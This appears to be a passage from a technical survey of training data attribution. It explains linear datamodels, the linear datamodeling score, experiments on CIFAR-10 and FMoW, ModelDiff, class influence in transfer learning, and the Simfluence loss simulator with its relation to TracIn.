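We can estimate the size of this effect from the variance of the output, $\sigma^2$. A weight estimated by a difference of means has a variance of $4\sigma^2/m$, and each example's inclusion has a variance of 1/4 at $\alpha = 0.5$, so the errors in $n$ weights together add about $n\sigma^2/m$ to the squared error. With 50,000 images ($n$) and 100,000 networks ($m$), that is half the variance of the output. This is consistent with the comparison by Ilyas and colleagues, in which the squared error was 49% higher for differences of means (2.05) than for LASSO (1.38).

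Least squares without a penalty adds an error of roughly $n\sigma^2/(m-n)$. With 300,000 networks, this is a fifth of the variance. If the choice of subset explains only a tenth of the variance, such a datamodel does worse than always predicting the average. LASSO avoids most of this error because a weight fixed at zero adds no noise.

### The linear datamodeling score

*TRAK* (2023), which presented a gradient-based attribution method of the same name, also introduced a way to test any attribution method against retraining. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) treats a method's scores as if they were the weights of a datamodel. Let $\tau_i(x)$ be the score that a method gives to training example $z_i$ for the target $x$, and let $S_1, S_2, \dots$ be random subsets of a fixed size that the method has not used. Then

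$$\text{LDS}(x) = \operatorname{rankcorr}\Big(\sum_{i:\,z_i\in S_j}\tau_i(x),\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[f(x;S_j)\big]\Big)$$

where the rank correlation runs over the subsets $S_j$. To compute it, a researcher adds up the scores of the examples in each subset, retrains on each subset, and checks whether the sums put the subsets in the same order as the outputs do. The overall LDS, which is at best 1, is the average over many targets. Computing the correlation for each target separately avoids the pooling problem described above.

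In the four-example case, the weights 3, 2, 1, 0 and the differences 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 both get an LDS of 1, because their sums rank the six subsets identically. Rescaling the scores or adding a constant to all of them therefore doesn't change the LDS. A method can get an LDS of 1 even if it overstates every effect tenfold or gives a negative score to an example that has no effect.

Seed noise lowers the LDS of even a perfect method. The definition uses the expected output over training randomness, but researchers can average only a limited number of runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for the remaining noise. Without such a correction, scores from papers that averaged different numbers of runs are not directly comparable. The retraining also takes a lot of compute. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*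 (2025) describes the LDS as one of the most widely used metrics in recent research, but too compute-intensive to use in practice for tuning an attribution method's settings.

The LDS assumes that the effect of a subset is the sum of its members' effects, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes. For this reason, *Concept-TRAK* (2025) rejects the score in its study of how image generators learn concepts such as eyeglasses. If a concept is common in the training data, many examples of it remain after half of the data is removed. The probability of generating it may barely change until enough examples are missing, and then change sharply. The paper makes this objection about removing the most influential half, but removing a random half would leave even more examples of the concept.

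### Why might a linear function be enough?

Ilyas and colleagues write that they have very little justification for expecting a linear function to capture training, and they leave open why it works. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a partial answer. Harmonic analysis breaks a complicated function into a sum of simple ones, much as a sound can be broken into pure tones. Here, each simple function depends on the presence of one particular set of training examples.

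Take two training examples at $\alpha = 0.5$, and let $s_i$ be +1 if example $i$ is present and −1 if it is absent. If the two are duplicates, so that either is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, the output is

$$\tfrac34 + \tfrac14 s_1 + \tfrac14 s_2 - \tfrac14 s_1 s_2$$

If instead the output rises only when both are present, it is

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 s_1 + \tfrac14 s_2 + \tfrac14 s_1 s_2$$

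The product $s_1s_2$ represents the interaction between the two examples. More examples add terms for triples and larger groups, and all the terms together can represent any function of the set of examples present.

Saunshi and colleagues prove that the best linear datamodel keeps the constant and single-example terms exactly and drops the rest. Its average squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients, which is 1/16 in both cases above. They also prove that, without a penalty, each example's weight is its average influence over random subsets. Ilyas and colleagues had shown this for half-size subsets, and the new proof covers every $\alpha$, provided each example enters a subset independently. The LASSO penalty moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest weights to zero.

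The success of linear datamodels must therefore mean that the interaction terms are small. Saunshi and colleagues relate their size to a property called noise stability. Start with a random subset $S$ and make a second subset $S'$ by keeping each example's status, in or out, with probability $\rho$ and otherwise drawing it again at random. Let $B_k$ be the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that involve exactly $k$ examples. Then

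$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(S)\,f(S')\big] = \sum_{k\ge 0} B_k\,\rho^k$$

Redrawing the data weakens the terms for large groups most, because a term survives only if all its members keep their status. If the outputs for $S$ and $S'$ remain similar anyway, the terms for large groups must be small. Dividing the left-hand side by $\mathbb{E}[f(S)^2]$ gives the normalised stability $\bar h(\rho)$, and the share of the output that a linear function cannot represent is bounded:

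$$\frac{\sum_{k\ge2}B_k}{\sum_{k\ge0}B_k} \;\le\; \frac{1-\bar h(\rho)}{1-\rho^2}$$

Saunshi and colleagues argue that networks should be stable in this sense, because two large random training sets drawn from the same source ought to produce similar behaviour on a test image.

They also use stability at several values of $\rho$ to estimate how well a linear datamodel would fit, without fitting one. The number of models this requires does not depend on the size of the dataset. For each of three values of $\rho$, they trained 12,000 networks on subsets containing about half of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For almost half of 1,000 test images, the estimated share that a linear function could not represent was below 0.1. The fit was best for images that the networks confidently got right or wrong, and much worse for those near the decision boundary.

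This result supports linearity less than it appears to, because the denominator includes $B_0$, the square of the average output. If an image's margin is always large, its interactions will have a small share even if the variation around its average is far from linear. In the two-example case, the interaction accounts for one third of the variance whether the examples are duplicates or work only together. But its normalised share is 0.08 for the duplicates and 0.25 for the other pair, because the duplicates have a higher average output. The poor fit near the boundary may have the same cause, since the average margin there is close to zero.

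Subtracting the average output first would give a stricter test. A linear function's outputs on $S$ and $S'$ have a correlation of exactly $\rho$, and any interaction between training examples lowers it.

The choice of margin may also explain some of the linearity. Suppose that each similar training image adds 1 to the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong). Starting from even odds, the first image raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but the sixth raises it only from 0.993 to 0.998, even though both add the same amount to the log-odds. Saunshi and colleagues prove that in an idealised model of this kind, individual effects on the log-odds add up exactly. If the probability instead jumps sharply at a threshold, the effect of deleting a group can exceed the sum of the individual effects by a factor that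 grows exponentially with the size of the group. The idealised model assumes that the log-odds are linear in the number of similar images, so it illustrates how margins could help but doesn't show that real networks work this way. The rise from 0.053 to 0.213 when Ilyas and colleagues switched to margins is better evidence.

### What averaging over random subsets hides

Random subsets of a large dataset are much alike. If CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 pictures of horses, a random half contains about 2,500 of them, and almost always between 2,400 and 2,600. Nearly any smooth curve looks like a straight line over such a narrow range, so a datamodel can predict the outcomes for new random subsets very well without having learned what happens when only 500 horses remain. Ilyas and colleagues make the same point mathematically by showing that the average influences are approximately the slopes of the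 true function near the chosen $\alpha$. Training on the full dataset ($\alpha = 1$) is at the edge of the possible range, well away from $\alpha = 0.5$.

For small groups, the averaging hides how the examples interact. In the two-example case, every example has a weight of 0.5, whether the pair are duplicates or work only together, so a datamodel would predict that deleting one example lowers the output by 0.5. Deleting one example from the full dataset actually lowers the output by 0 for the duplicates and by 1 for the other pair. More training runs would not help, since the weights are already the best a linear function can have.

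The LDS has the same limitation, because different functions can have the same individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points this out for datamodels that include interactions. Reducing such a datamodel to one score per example before computing the LDS discards what it learned about joint effects. The paper recommends comparing the datamodel's predictions for whole subsets directly with the retrained outputs.

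*ModelPred* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) departs further from the linear datamodel by training a neural network to predict a model's parameters from the contents of its training set. Anyone can then run the predicted model on any input. A datamodel needs a separate regression for each new target, and that regression needs the trained networks' outputs on the target. Ilyas and colleagues stored only the outputs and not the networks, so they would have to train new networks to add a photograph they had not chosen in advance. ModelPred can also accept training examples from outside the original dataset because it uses their contents, whereas a datamodel's inclusion vector has entries only for the original examples.

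ModelPred collects its training data by adding examples one at a time in random orders and retraining after each addition, as in sampling for Data Shapley. The predictor can then learn how the parameters respond to a single new example. Its loss function has three parts: the distance between the predicted and actual parameters, the difference in performance between the models with those parameters, and the slope of the original training loss at the predicted parameters, which should be close to zero if training has finished. Zeng and colleagues report rank correlations mostly above 0.97 between the accuracies of the predicted and actual models.

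Their theory covers training problems in which the learned parameters change smoothly with the data, such as those with a single best solution. Deep networks are harder because the predictor must output every parameter, possibly millions of numbers, and two runs from different random weights can behave similarly with very different parameters. A datamodel avoids both problems by predicting only one output of the network, averaged over random seeds.

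## What have datamodels revealed about trained models?

A linear datamodel predicts the result of a training run just by adding up weights, so researchers can compare a huge number of possible training sets and retrain on only the few that look interesting. Ilyas and colleagues used their CIFAR-10 datamodels this way to find out how many training images a single prediction depends on.

### How fragile is a prediction?

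The data support of a target image is the smallest set of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify the target on average, meaning that its average margin drops below zero. Finding this set exactly would require retraining on every possible subset. A linear datamodel simplifies the search, because the $k$ images whose removal should lower the margin most are those with the largest weights.

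For each of 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, the researchers removed the 10 training images with the largest datamodel weights, then the top 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280. They trained 20 networks on each reduced dataset and interpolated to estimate how many removals would bring the test image's average margin to zero. When they checked these estimates by retraining without that many images, the new networks misclassified only 67% of the test images, so they raised every estimate by a fifth. Networks retrained with the larger removals misclassified 92%.

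Half of the test images had an estimated data support of at most a few hundred training images (under 200 in the paper's summary, 250 or fewer in its results section). For 20% of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough.

Retraining confirmed most of these flips, so we know that the removed images were necessary for the correct answer. The true data support may be smaller, because the researchers tested only sets chosen by datamodel weight, and a smaller set might also flip the prediction. For the 8% of targets that the networks still classified correctly, the estimate was too low.

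The choice of images matters more than their number. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the search using influence functions, TracIn, similarity in a network's internal representation, and random selection from the target's class. Even the best of these needed more than 600 removals to flip a fifth of the targets, compared with 40 for datamodels. The comparison was unequal because the datamodels drew on 300,000 trained networks, while the influence functions covered only the last layer of one. But averaging the internal representations of up to 1,000 networks made no noticeable difference, so the number of networks probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

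Predictions are even more sensitive to mislabelled training images than to missing ones, because a mislabelled image also teaches the network the wrong answer. For each of the same 300 test images, the researchers found the wrong class that networks trained on the full dataset rated highest, gave that label to the training images with the largest weights, and retrained. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 training images was enough to flip the prediction. A test image can therefore have a large data support, with plenty of similar training images to replace any that are missing, and still be easy to flip by changing labels.

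### Predicting the effect of removing chosen images

Flipping a prediction requires only a good ranking of the training images. A more demanding test is whether the weights also predict how far the margin will move. If $R$ is the set of removed images, the datamodel's prediction is the sum of their weights, which we can compare with the actual change:

$$\sum_{i:\,z_i\in R}\theta_i \quad\text{against}\quad \mathbb{E}[f(x;S)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x;S\setminus R)]$$

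Ilyas and colleagues measured the actual change for the 300 CIFAR-10 images and for 100 images from Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a collection of satellite photographs labelled by land use, such as "port". They removed between 10 and 1,280 training images at a time, choosing either those with the largest or most negative datamodel weights or those that influence functions, TracIn or internal representations ranked as closest to the target. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for FMoW.

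These training sets contained more than 97% of the data, and the missing images were chosen for their connection to the target. The CIFAR-10 datamodels are linear and were fitted using random halves of the data, so there was no guarantee that they would still work here.

The correlations have some limits as evidence because they pool sets of very different sizes. Removing 1,280 important images naturally has a larger effect than removing 10, so a method could get part of the correlation just by predicting larger effects for larger sets. Ilyas and colleagues report even stronger correlations within each way of choosing the images, but these still combine different set sizes. The roughly linear relationship in plots for five individual targets is more convincing.

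Like the LDS, these correlations can't show whether the predictions are consistently too large. There is some reason to expect this error when the same weights are used both to choose the images and to predict the effect of removing them. An image may have one of the largest weights partly because of noise, so the sum of the largest weights will tend to be too high. The LASSO penalty has the opposite effect because it shrinks weights. Sets chosen by other methods are less prone to this overestimate.

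The smallest removed sets contained 10 images, so the experiment did not test predictions about removing a single image. A datamodel can be badly wrong about those, as the earlier example of two duplicates showed. Some of these errors may cancel out in larger sets.

Ilyas and colleagues also looked for cases where the predictions would fail. When they removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of CIFAR-10, there was more unexplained variation, but the correlation between predicted and actual effects was still high. Removing up to 2,560 images whose weights were all zero had a negligible effect, as predicted, although some of those images could have mattered as a group. The correlation was weaker, but still high, for sets that TracIn or influence functions identified as harmful to the target.

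The FMoW result concerns much weaker classifiers. Even when trained on all the data, these networks picked the correct category out of 62 only 34% of the time. The researchers deliberately did not start from a pretrained network, so that all the influence would come from FMoW itself. The correlation of 0.90 therefore shows that datamodels can track the margins of networks that usually give the wrong answer, but not whether they would do as well for a good satellite classifier.

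### Test images that are nearly in the training set

The training images with the largest positive weights often closely resemble the target, and some are almost the same photograph. Datamodels can therefore help find train-test leakage, in which a test image nearly duplicates a training image or shows the same scene. Leakage is a problem because it lets a network do well on the test by memorizing.

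For every CIFAR-10 test image, Ilyas and colleagues selected ten training images by datamodel weight and asked nine crowd workers to mark any that showed the same object. (These were the ten images with the largest weights according to the main text, but the five largest and five lowest according to an appendix, with almost all the leakage among the largest.) For about 10% of the test set, more than half of the workers marked the same training image.

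This figure depends on human judgement, since CIFAR-10 has no record of where each photograph came from. Two different cars of the same model could look identical at such a low resolution, and showing the workers several candidates for each target gives them more chances to mistake such images for duplicates. But the workers could not mark a duplicate that was missing from the ten candidates. A test image with dozens of near-duplicates might even be harder to detect, because the datamodel can divide the weight among them and leave each with too little.

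Each FMoW image comes with geographic coordinates, which allow a check for leakage that doesn't rely on appearance. Ilyas and colleagues chose a distance and counted a test image as leaked if any training image lay within that distance. They then checked whether that training image had one of the ten largest weights in the test image's datamodel. At every distance they tried, they found a larger share of the leaked images this way than by searching for the nearest neighbours in a network's internal representation.

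Distance is an objective but loose measure. About 20% of FMoW test images lie within a quarter of a mile of a training image, and about 80% lie within 2.6 miles, but photographs taken that far apart may show quite different places. The experiment shows that datamodels are good at matching nearby images. Measuring how much the leakage raised test accuracy on either dataset would require removing the matching training images and retraining, as Feldman and Zhang did for their pairs.

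### Grouping images by the training data they depend on

We can also compare the datamodels of different targets. The weights for a target form a list of $n$ numbers, one for each training image. If two targets have similar lists, networks rely on much the same training images to classify both. Ilyas and colleagues call such a list a datamodel embedding and use it to look for groups of related images.

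They measured the similarity of two lists $\theta$ and $\theta'$ by

$$K(\theta,\theta') = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\theta-\theta'\|^2}{2s^2}\Big)$$

which is 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $s$. They then divided the images in each CIFAR-10 class into clusters so that the similarities between clusters were as low as possible. Each of the clusters they display seems to contain a distinct kind of picture. However, these were the tightest clusters, and the only evidence that they are meaningful is that their members look alike.

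The researchers used retraining to test a second method, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the lists vary most. Each direction is a list of positive and negative numbers, again one for each training image. Each target has a score for how closely its own list aligns with the direction. Targets with the highest scores tended to share a feature such as pose or colour. Those with the lowest scores often had the same feature but a different label, or the same label without the feature.

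If a direction reflects how networks use their data, removing the training images with its largest positive numbers should lower the margins of high-scoring targets and raise those of low-scoring ones. Ilyas and colleagues removed these images, retrained, and found this pattern in the 100 test images with the highest scores and the 100 with the lowest. Removing the images with the most negative numbers had the opposite effect. The average margin over the whole test set hardly changed in either case. A direction thus identifies training data that helps one kind of image at the expense of another, a trade-off that would not show up in overall accuracy.

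Datamodel embeddings also vary along many more directions than a network's internal representation. Ten directions capture at least 90% of the variation in the internal representation, whereas 500 capture only half of the variation in the embeddings. Ilyas and colleagues take this as a sign that the embeddings hold richer information. Some of the variation may be noise, though, because random errors in 50,000 estimated weights would also spread it over many directions. Features that recur in both training and test images are better evidence. The researchers could still see one in the 76th direction, although they judged this only by eye.

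### Comparing two ways of training

Because each entry in an embedding refers to the same training image, we can also compare embeddings from different kinds of network. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, used this to find out what changes when developers alter the training method but keep the dataset the same. They fitted one set of datamodels for each method, using between 50,000 and 120,000 networks per set, and scaled every list of weights to length 1. For each test image, they then subtracted the part of the first list that the second could account for:

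$$\theta^{(1\setminus 2)} = \theta^{(1)} - \big(\theta^{(1)}\cdot\theta^{(2)}\big)\,\theta^{(2)}$$

Suppose only two training images matter for a photograph of a spider, a close-up of another spider and a picture of a web. Their weights are (0.6, 0.8) under the first method and (1, 0) under the second. The dot product of the two lists is 0.6, so the remainder is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), which is the first method's reliance on the web.

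Shah and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on these remainders and looked at the test images that scored highest in each direction. They guessed what feature the images shared, added it to the whole test set, and measured how the predictions changed, averaging over 500 networks for each method.

The spider example comes from their first experiment. The networks learned to recognise 17 kinds of living thing, either from the original photographs or with data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips them during training. Augmentation raised accuracy from about 81% to 89%, but it also made the networks more likely to mistake a web for a spider. Adding a faint web pattern to images raised average confidence in "spider" by 11% in networks trained with augmentation and 1% in those trained without it. (The paper also gives the first figure as 13% and 15% in other places.) The effect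 grew as the researchers allowed smaller crops, perhaps because a small crop may contain the web but not the spider.

The second experiment used photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto various backgrounds. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were right about 89% of the time, compared with 64% for networks trained from random weights. Pretraining also removed one misleading association and introduced another. Adding a yellow patch to the image raised the confidence in "land bird" of networks trained from random weights by 12%, but slightly lowered that of the pretrained networks. Adding a human face raised the pretrained networks' confidence by up to 4% and left the other networks almost unaffected.

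A third experiment compared two settings of the training algorithm on CIFAR-10. Adding a pattern of rectangles to images raised confidence in "truck" by 7% in networks trained with a lower learning rate and larger batches, and by 2% in the others. Adding a black-and-white patch raised confidence in "dog" by 14% and 9% respectively, so both kinds of network used this feature, but to different degrees.

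These tests show that the networks respond differently to the added features. They don't show that the training images identified by the datamodels caused the difference. Shah and colleagues do prove a connection between the two. Let $\Theta^{(1)}$ and $\Theta^{(2)}$ be tables of the weights for all test images under each method, and $u$ a direction. If the datamodels were perfect, then

$$\|\Theta^{(1)}u\|^2 - \|\Theta^{(2)}u\|^2$$

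would measure how much more sensitive the first method is to reweighting the training data along $u$. But the researchers did not reweight the data and retrain. Removing the training photographs that contain webs, and retraining with and without augmentation, would have tested the explanation directly.

The datamodels were still useful for suggesting what to test. The analysis found similar directions even among test images for which both methods gave the same predictions, where comparing predictions alone could not have found any. It also showed that pretraining can matter more than network design. On the bird photographs, a large pretrained network's dependence on its training data was much like that of a smaller pretrained network, and less like that of the same large network trained from scratch.

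### Which pretraining classes help?

Transfer learning means training a network on one dataset and then adapting it to another. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) examines which parts of the first dataset help with the second. The researchers trained 7,540 networks on ImageNet, each on a random half of its 1,000 classes, and then retrained only the last layer for the new task. They measured the influence of each ImageNet class on a target image as the mean probability of the correct label among networks trained with that class, minus the mean among networks trained without it.

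They removed whole classes because removing a single photograph from more than a million was unlikely to have a measurable effect. Using random halves of the classes also helped with redundancy between classes, since ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog.

With CIFAR-10 as the new task, the most helpful ImageNet classes included "tailed frog" and "sorrel horse", which match the CIFAR-10 labels "frog" and "horse". "Bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle" were among the most harmful. When Jain and colleagues retrained without the most harmful classes, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 83.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4% to 87.6% on a dataset of pet breeds. Keeping only classes whose names were related to the new labels also worked well for pets, but it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 75.5%, so classes can be useful without an obvious connection to the task.

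Ten of the eleven datasets tested showed some improvement, and flowers showed none. For aircraft and for Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, the gain was smaller than the typical difference between runs. The reported figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they are the best results from removing various numbers of classes. Still, the gains on CIFAR-10 and pets are several times larger than the variation between runs, so retraining confirmed that some of ImageNet harmed those tasks.

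The results for individual images were much less reliable. The class "sorrel horse" had a strongly negative influence on one CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, which networks often misclassified as a horse, and removing that class made the correct answer more common. Jain and colleagues checked 26 of the 30 class-image pairs with the most negative influence. Removing the class improved the prediction for 16 images, worsened it for 9 and made no difference to one. In a larger group of 112 images, predictions improved for 53% and worsened for 34%. Removing a class is therefore better than chance but far from dependable as a way to correct a particular mistake, and it also takes away training data that may have been useful in other ways.

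For class influences, regression worked about as well as the difference of means. For individual ImageNet photographs, the researchers preferred datamodels, which they fitted to another 71,828 networks. Many of the photographs with the most positive weights were near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images. Those with the most negative weights were often mislabelled or misleading. One showed a flying lawnmower that resembled an aeroplane in the test set. These explanations are plausible, but they are based on how the photographs look, and no retraining experiment confirmed them.

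### How far do results from small image classifiers carry?

Some evidence suggests that influence is similar across related networks. When Ilyas and colleagues trained a larger network on the reduced CIFAR-10 datasets, the original datamodels still predicted the effects, though less accurately. Jain and colleagues also found that their class rankings worked fairly well for a larger network than the one that produced them. The rankings did not carry over well to other tasks. Removing the classes that harmed performance on CIFAR-10 helped less on other datasets than removing the classes that harmed performance on those datasets.

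Language models differ from these classifiers in ways that probably matter more than size. The CIFAR-10 networks went through their training images 24 times, whereas a language model may see a document only once or twice, and Zhang and colleagues found almost no influence on a typical new document even after 60 passes. (Later work on selecting data for language models relies on approximations to datamodels instead of fitting them to full training runs.)

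Data support is also harder to define for text. A language model can express the same answer in many ways, so it is less clear when its answer has become wrong than it is for a CIFAR-10 network, which chooses from ten labels. A researcher could instead track the probability of one answer and look for the documents whose removal lowers it most. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing a few hundred training images was enough to make the network's answer wrong, but a researcher might have to remove far more documents if thousands of web pages state the same fact.

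## How does Simfluence simulate a training run?

Datamodels ignore the order in which examples arrive. Guu and colleagues chose a harder task for Simfluence, in which the order matters.

Let $c_t$ be the batch of examples at step $t$, so that the curriculum for a run of $T$ steps is $c=(c_1,\dots,c_T)$. Let $L_t$ be the loss on the target after step $t$. A simulator takes the curriculum and the loss before training, and returns a predicted loss for every step, known as the loss trajectory:

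$$(c,\,L_0)\;\mapsto\;\hat L_1,\hat L_2,\dots,\hat L_T$$

A leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing one example. By giving a simulator different curricula, a developer can predict what would happen without a whole group of documents, with two groups in the opposite order, or with one document repeated ten times. The simulated trajectory also shows at which steps the loss would rise or fall.

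Carrying out the training run would give a perfect answer, so a simulator is useful only if it is much faster. Guu and colleagues' simulator takes milliseconds. It learns from records of earlier runs, each consisting of the batches and the target's losses. They argue that developers often have such records already, because they retrain a model several times before settling on one, except when pretraining large language models, where a single run can take months.

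### From one loss to the next

Their simulator, Simfluence-Linear, predicts each loss from the previous one:

$$L_t = a(c_t)\,L_{t-1} + b(c_t),\qquad a(c_t)=\sum_{i\in c_t}a_i,\quad b(c_t)=\sum_{i\in c_t}b_i$$

Each training example $i$ has two learned values, $a_i$ and $b_i$. To predict the loss on a target after a training step, Simfluence multiplies the previous loss by the sum of the $a_i$ in the batch, then adds the sum of the $b_i$. It simulates a run by starting from the initial loss $L_0$ and repeating this calculation for each batch, using each predicted loss to calculate the next. The learned values describe effects on only one target, so each target needs its own simulator.

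Guu and colleagues give the example of a batch with $a=0.5$ and $b=-2.1$, which halves the loss and then subtracts 2.1. A loss of 10 would become 2.9, but a loss of 4 would become −0.1. The formula allows this even though a language model's usual loss cannot be negative.

When a batch contains several examples, each $a_i$ is only a share of the total factor. If a batch has four examples that have no effect on the target, the total factor must be 1, so each example might have $a_i=0.25$. If we replace one of them with an example that halves the loss, the total must fall to 0.5, so the new example must have $a_i=-0.25$. With one example per batch, an example with no effect would have $a_i=1$, and one that halves the loss would have $a_i=0.5$. Guu and colleagues call $a_i$ the example's multiplicative influence, but we can read it directly as the factor that multiplies the loss only when the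 batch size is one.

Adding the shares also gives odd results. Two of the halving examples and two neutral ones in the same batch have a total factor of 0, which eliminates the loss. If the two halving examples were in separate batches, a quarter of the loss would remain. Values learned at one batch size therefore do not carry over to another.

### Order and redundancy

The effect of training order is easiest to see with one example per batch. Suppose the loss starts at 4, example 1 halves it ($a_1=0.5$, $b_1=0$), and example 2 subtracts 1 from it ($a_2=1$, $b_2=-1$).

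| Order | Loss at the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, then 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |

Halving removes 2 from a loss of 4 but only 1.5 from a loss of 3, so the final loss is lower if example 1 comes first.

More generally, if $a_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the example moves the loss part of the way towards a fixed level, $b_i/(1-a_i)$. An example with $a_i=0.5$ and $b_i=0.5$ has a level of 1, so it lowers a loss of 3 to 2 but raises a loss of 0.6 to 0.8. It can therefore help early in training and do harm later. Order affects the final loss when examples have different levels, because each update shrinks the effect of earlier ones. Order makes no difference if all the examples have the same level, or if they all only add to or subtract from the loss.

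The multiplicative term also produces diminishing returns. Guu and colleagues describe two examples that each halve the loss. Whichever comes first lowers it from 100 to 50, and the other lowers it from 50 to 25. The order affects how much of the reduction is credited to each example, but not the final loss. An additive simulator that had learned to subtract 50 for each would predict a loss of zero after both, and −50 if one of them appeared again.

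Simfluence can reproduce the earlier example of a duplicated sentence, where the loss on a question is 2.0 without the sentence and 0.2 with one or two copies. Setting $a_i=0$ and $b_i=0.2$ for each copy makes the loss 0.2 as soon as either appears in training. The simulator then correctly predicts the effect of deleting one copy or both, whereas a linear datamodel mispredicts the effect of deleting just one.

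### Fitting the values

Each recorded training step gives the regression one data point. The outcome is the loss after the step. There are $2n$ explanatory variables, two for each training example. One equals the loss before the step if the example was in the batch and 0 otherwise, and its coefficient is $a_i$. The other equals 1 if the example was in the batch and 0 otherwise, and its coefficient is $b_i$. Guu and colleagues choose the coefficients that minimise

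$$\sum_{t}\big(L_t-a(c_t)L_{t-1}-b(c_t)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_i^2+b_i^2\big)$$

where the first sum runs over all recorded steps of all runs. This is ridge regression. Unlike the LASSO, it penalises the squares of the coefficients, which shrinks them without setting them exactly to zero. The best coefficients have an exact formula, so no iterative search is necessary. The researchers choose $\lambda$ by checking predictions on two runs left out of the fit.

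With a batch size of one, the problem splits into $n$ separate regressions with two unknowns each. For each example $z_i$, we can plot the loss after each step on $z_i$ against the loss before it and draw the best-fitting line, which has slope $a_i$ and intercept $b_i$. If training on $z_i$ took the loss from 4 to 2.5 once and from 3 to 2 another time, the slope and intercept are both 0.5.

The penalty pulls both values towards zero, but an example with no effect has a slope of 1. An example with both values at zero would eliminate the loss in one step. If the records contain few steps on an example, the penalty therefore pushes the estimate towards a huge effect instead of none. Penalising each $a_i$ for its distance from the neutral value would avoid this.

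The regression is fitted using the true loss before each step, but the simulator has to use its own last prediction. An error of 0.1 in one prediction becomes an error of $0.1\times a(c_t)$ in the next, so errors shrink when the factors are below 1 and grow when they are above 1, even if every parameter is correct.

### Why at least 2n steps?

At a batch size of one, each example must appear in at least two recorded steps, because a line through one point can have any slope. With $n$ examples, that requires at least $2n$ steps, which could come from one run that goes through the data twice or two runs that each go through it once.

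Larger batches don't reduce this number, because there are still $2n$ unknowns and a regression without a penalty needs at least as many data points as unknowns. Each example must still appear in at least two steps, and the target's loss must differ between them. Otherwise we can't tell whether the example halved a loss of 4 or subtracted 2 from it. The batches must also vary. If two examples always appear together, the records determine only the sum of their values.

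Guu and colleagues construct a curriculum that uses the minimum number of steps. For batches of $k$ examples, they divide the $n$ examples into groups of $k+1$ and train on each group $k+1$ times, leaving out a different example each time. One pass through all the groups takes $n$ steps, and they make two passes. With ten examples and batches of four, there are two groups of five and 20 steps, just enough for the 20 unknowns. They prove that the solution is unique if the loss at each step differs between the two passes.

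This is a minimum for noise-free records of a process that obeys the formula. (With a penalty, the solution is unique even without any records, but then every value is zero.) Guu and colleagues say that 20$n$ to 60$n$ training steps were more than sufficient in their experiments, but they seem to be counting appearances of individual examples instead of steps. For instance, they fitted one simulator to 20 runs, each of which trained four times on 64 examples from a pool of 100. That makes 5,120 appearances, or about 51$n$, but only 1,280 steps, or about 13$n$, because each batch had four examples.

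The target must also be chosen before training starts, because its loss has to be computed during the run. Computing the loss less often saves work in each run but requires more runs. Either way, the amount of data required grows in proportion to $n$, which is manageable for a hundred fine-tuning examples but a serious obstacle for pretraining.

### TracIn as a simulator that only adds

Guu and colleagues show that removing the multiplicative term from their simulator, Simfluence, leaves TracIn. The two methods are related in this way even though Simfluence is retraining-based and TracIn is gradient-based, and *LoRIF* (2026) puts them in different families of method.

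Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin with an idealised version of TracIn for a run with one example per batch. Whenever the run trains on $z_i$, they credit $z_i$ with the resulting fall in the target's loss:

$$\text{TracIn-Ideal}(z_i,x)=\sum_{t:\,c_t=\{i\}}\big(L_{t-1}-L_t\big)$$

A positive score means the example helped, which is the opposite of the sign convention for leave-one-out. Each step's credit goes to one example, so the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in the loss, $L_0-L_T$.

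Now fix $a(c_t)=1$ in the simulator, so that every example can only add or subtract, and remove the penalty. The regression then has to find the constant $b_i$ that best fits the changes in loss at the steps on $z_i$. The least-squares answer is their average:

$$b_i=-\frac{\text{TracIn-Ideal}(z_i,x)}{\text{number of steps on }z_i}$$

If every example appears equally often, the TracIn scores and the additive values differ only in sign and scale.

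This additive version ignores the order of the examples, which matters in the two-example case. With example 1 first, the loss goes from 4 to 2 to 1, so example 1 gets a score of 2 and example 2 gets 1. With example 2 first, the loss goes from 4 to 3 to 1.5, so example 1 gets 1.5 and example 2 still gets 1. Averaging over both runs gives 1.75 for example 1 and 1 for example 2. An additive simulator with these values predicts a final loss of 1.25 in either order, but the true results are 1 and 1.5.

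K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, attribute the problem to TracIn-Ideal's definition of influence, which credits the example with the whole fall in loss even though the fall also depends on the model's current state. They recommend averaging the scores over many model states. Simfluence-Linear instead lets an example's effect depend on the state, but the only part of the state it uses is the current loss on the target.

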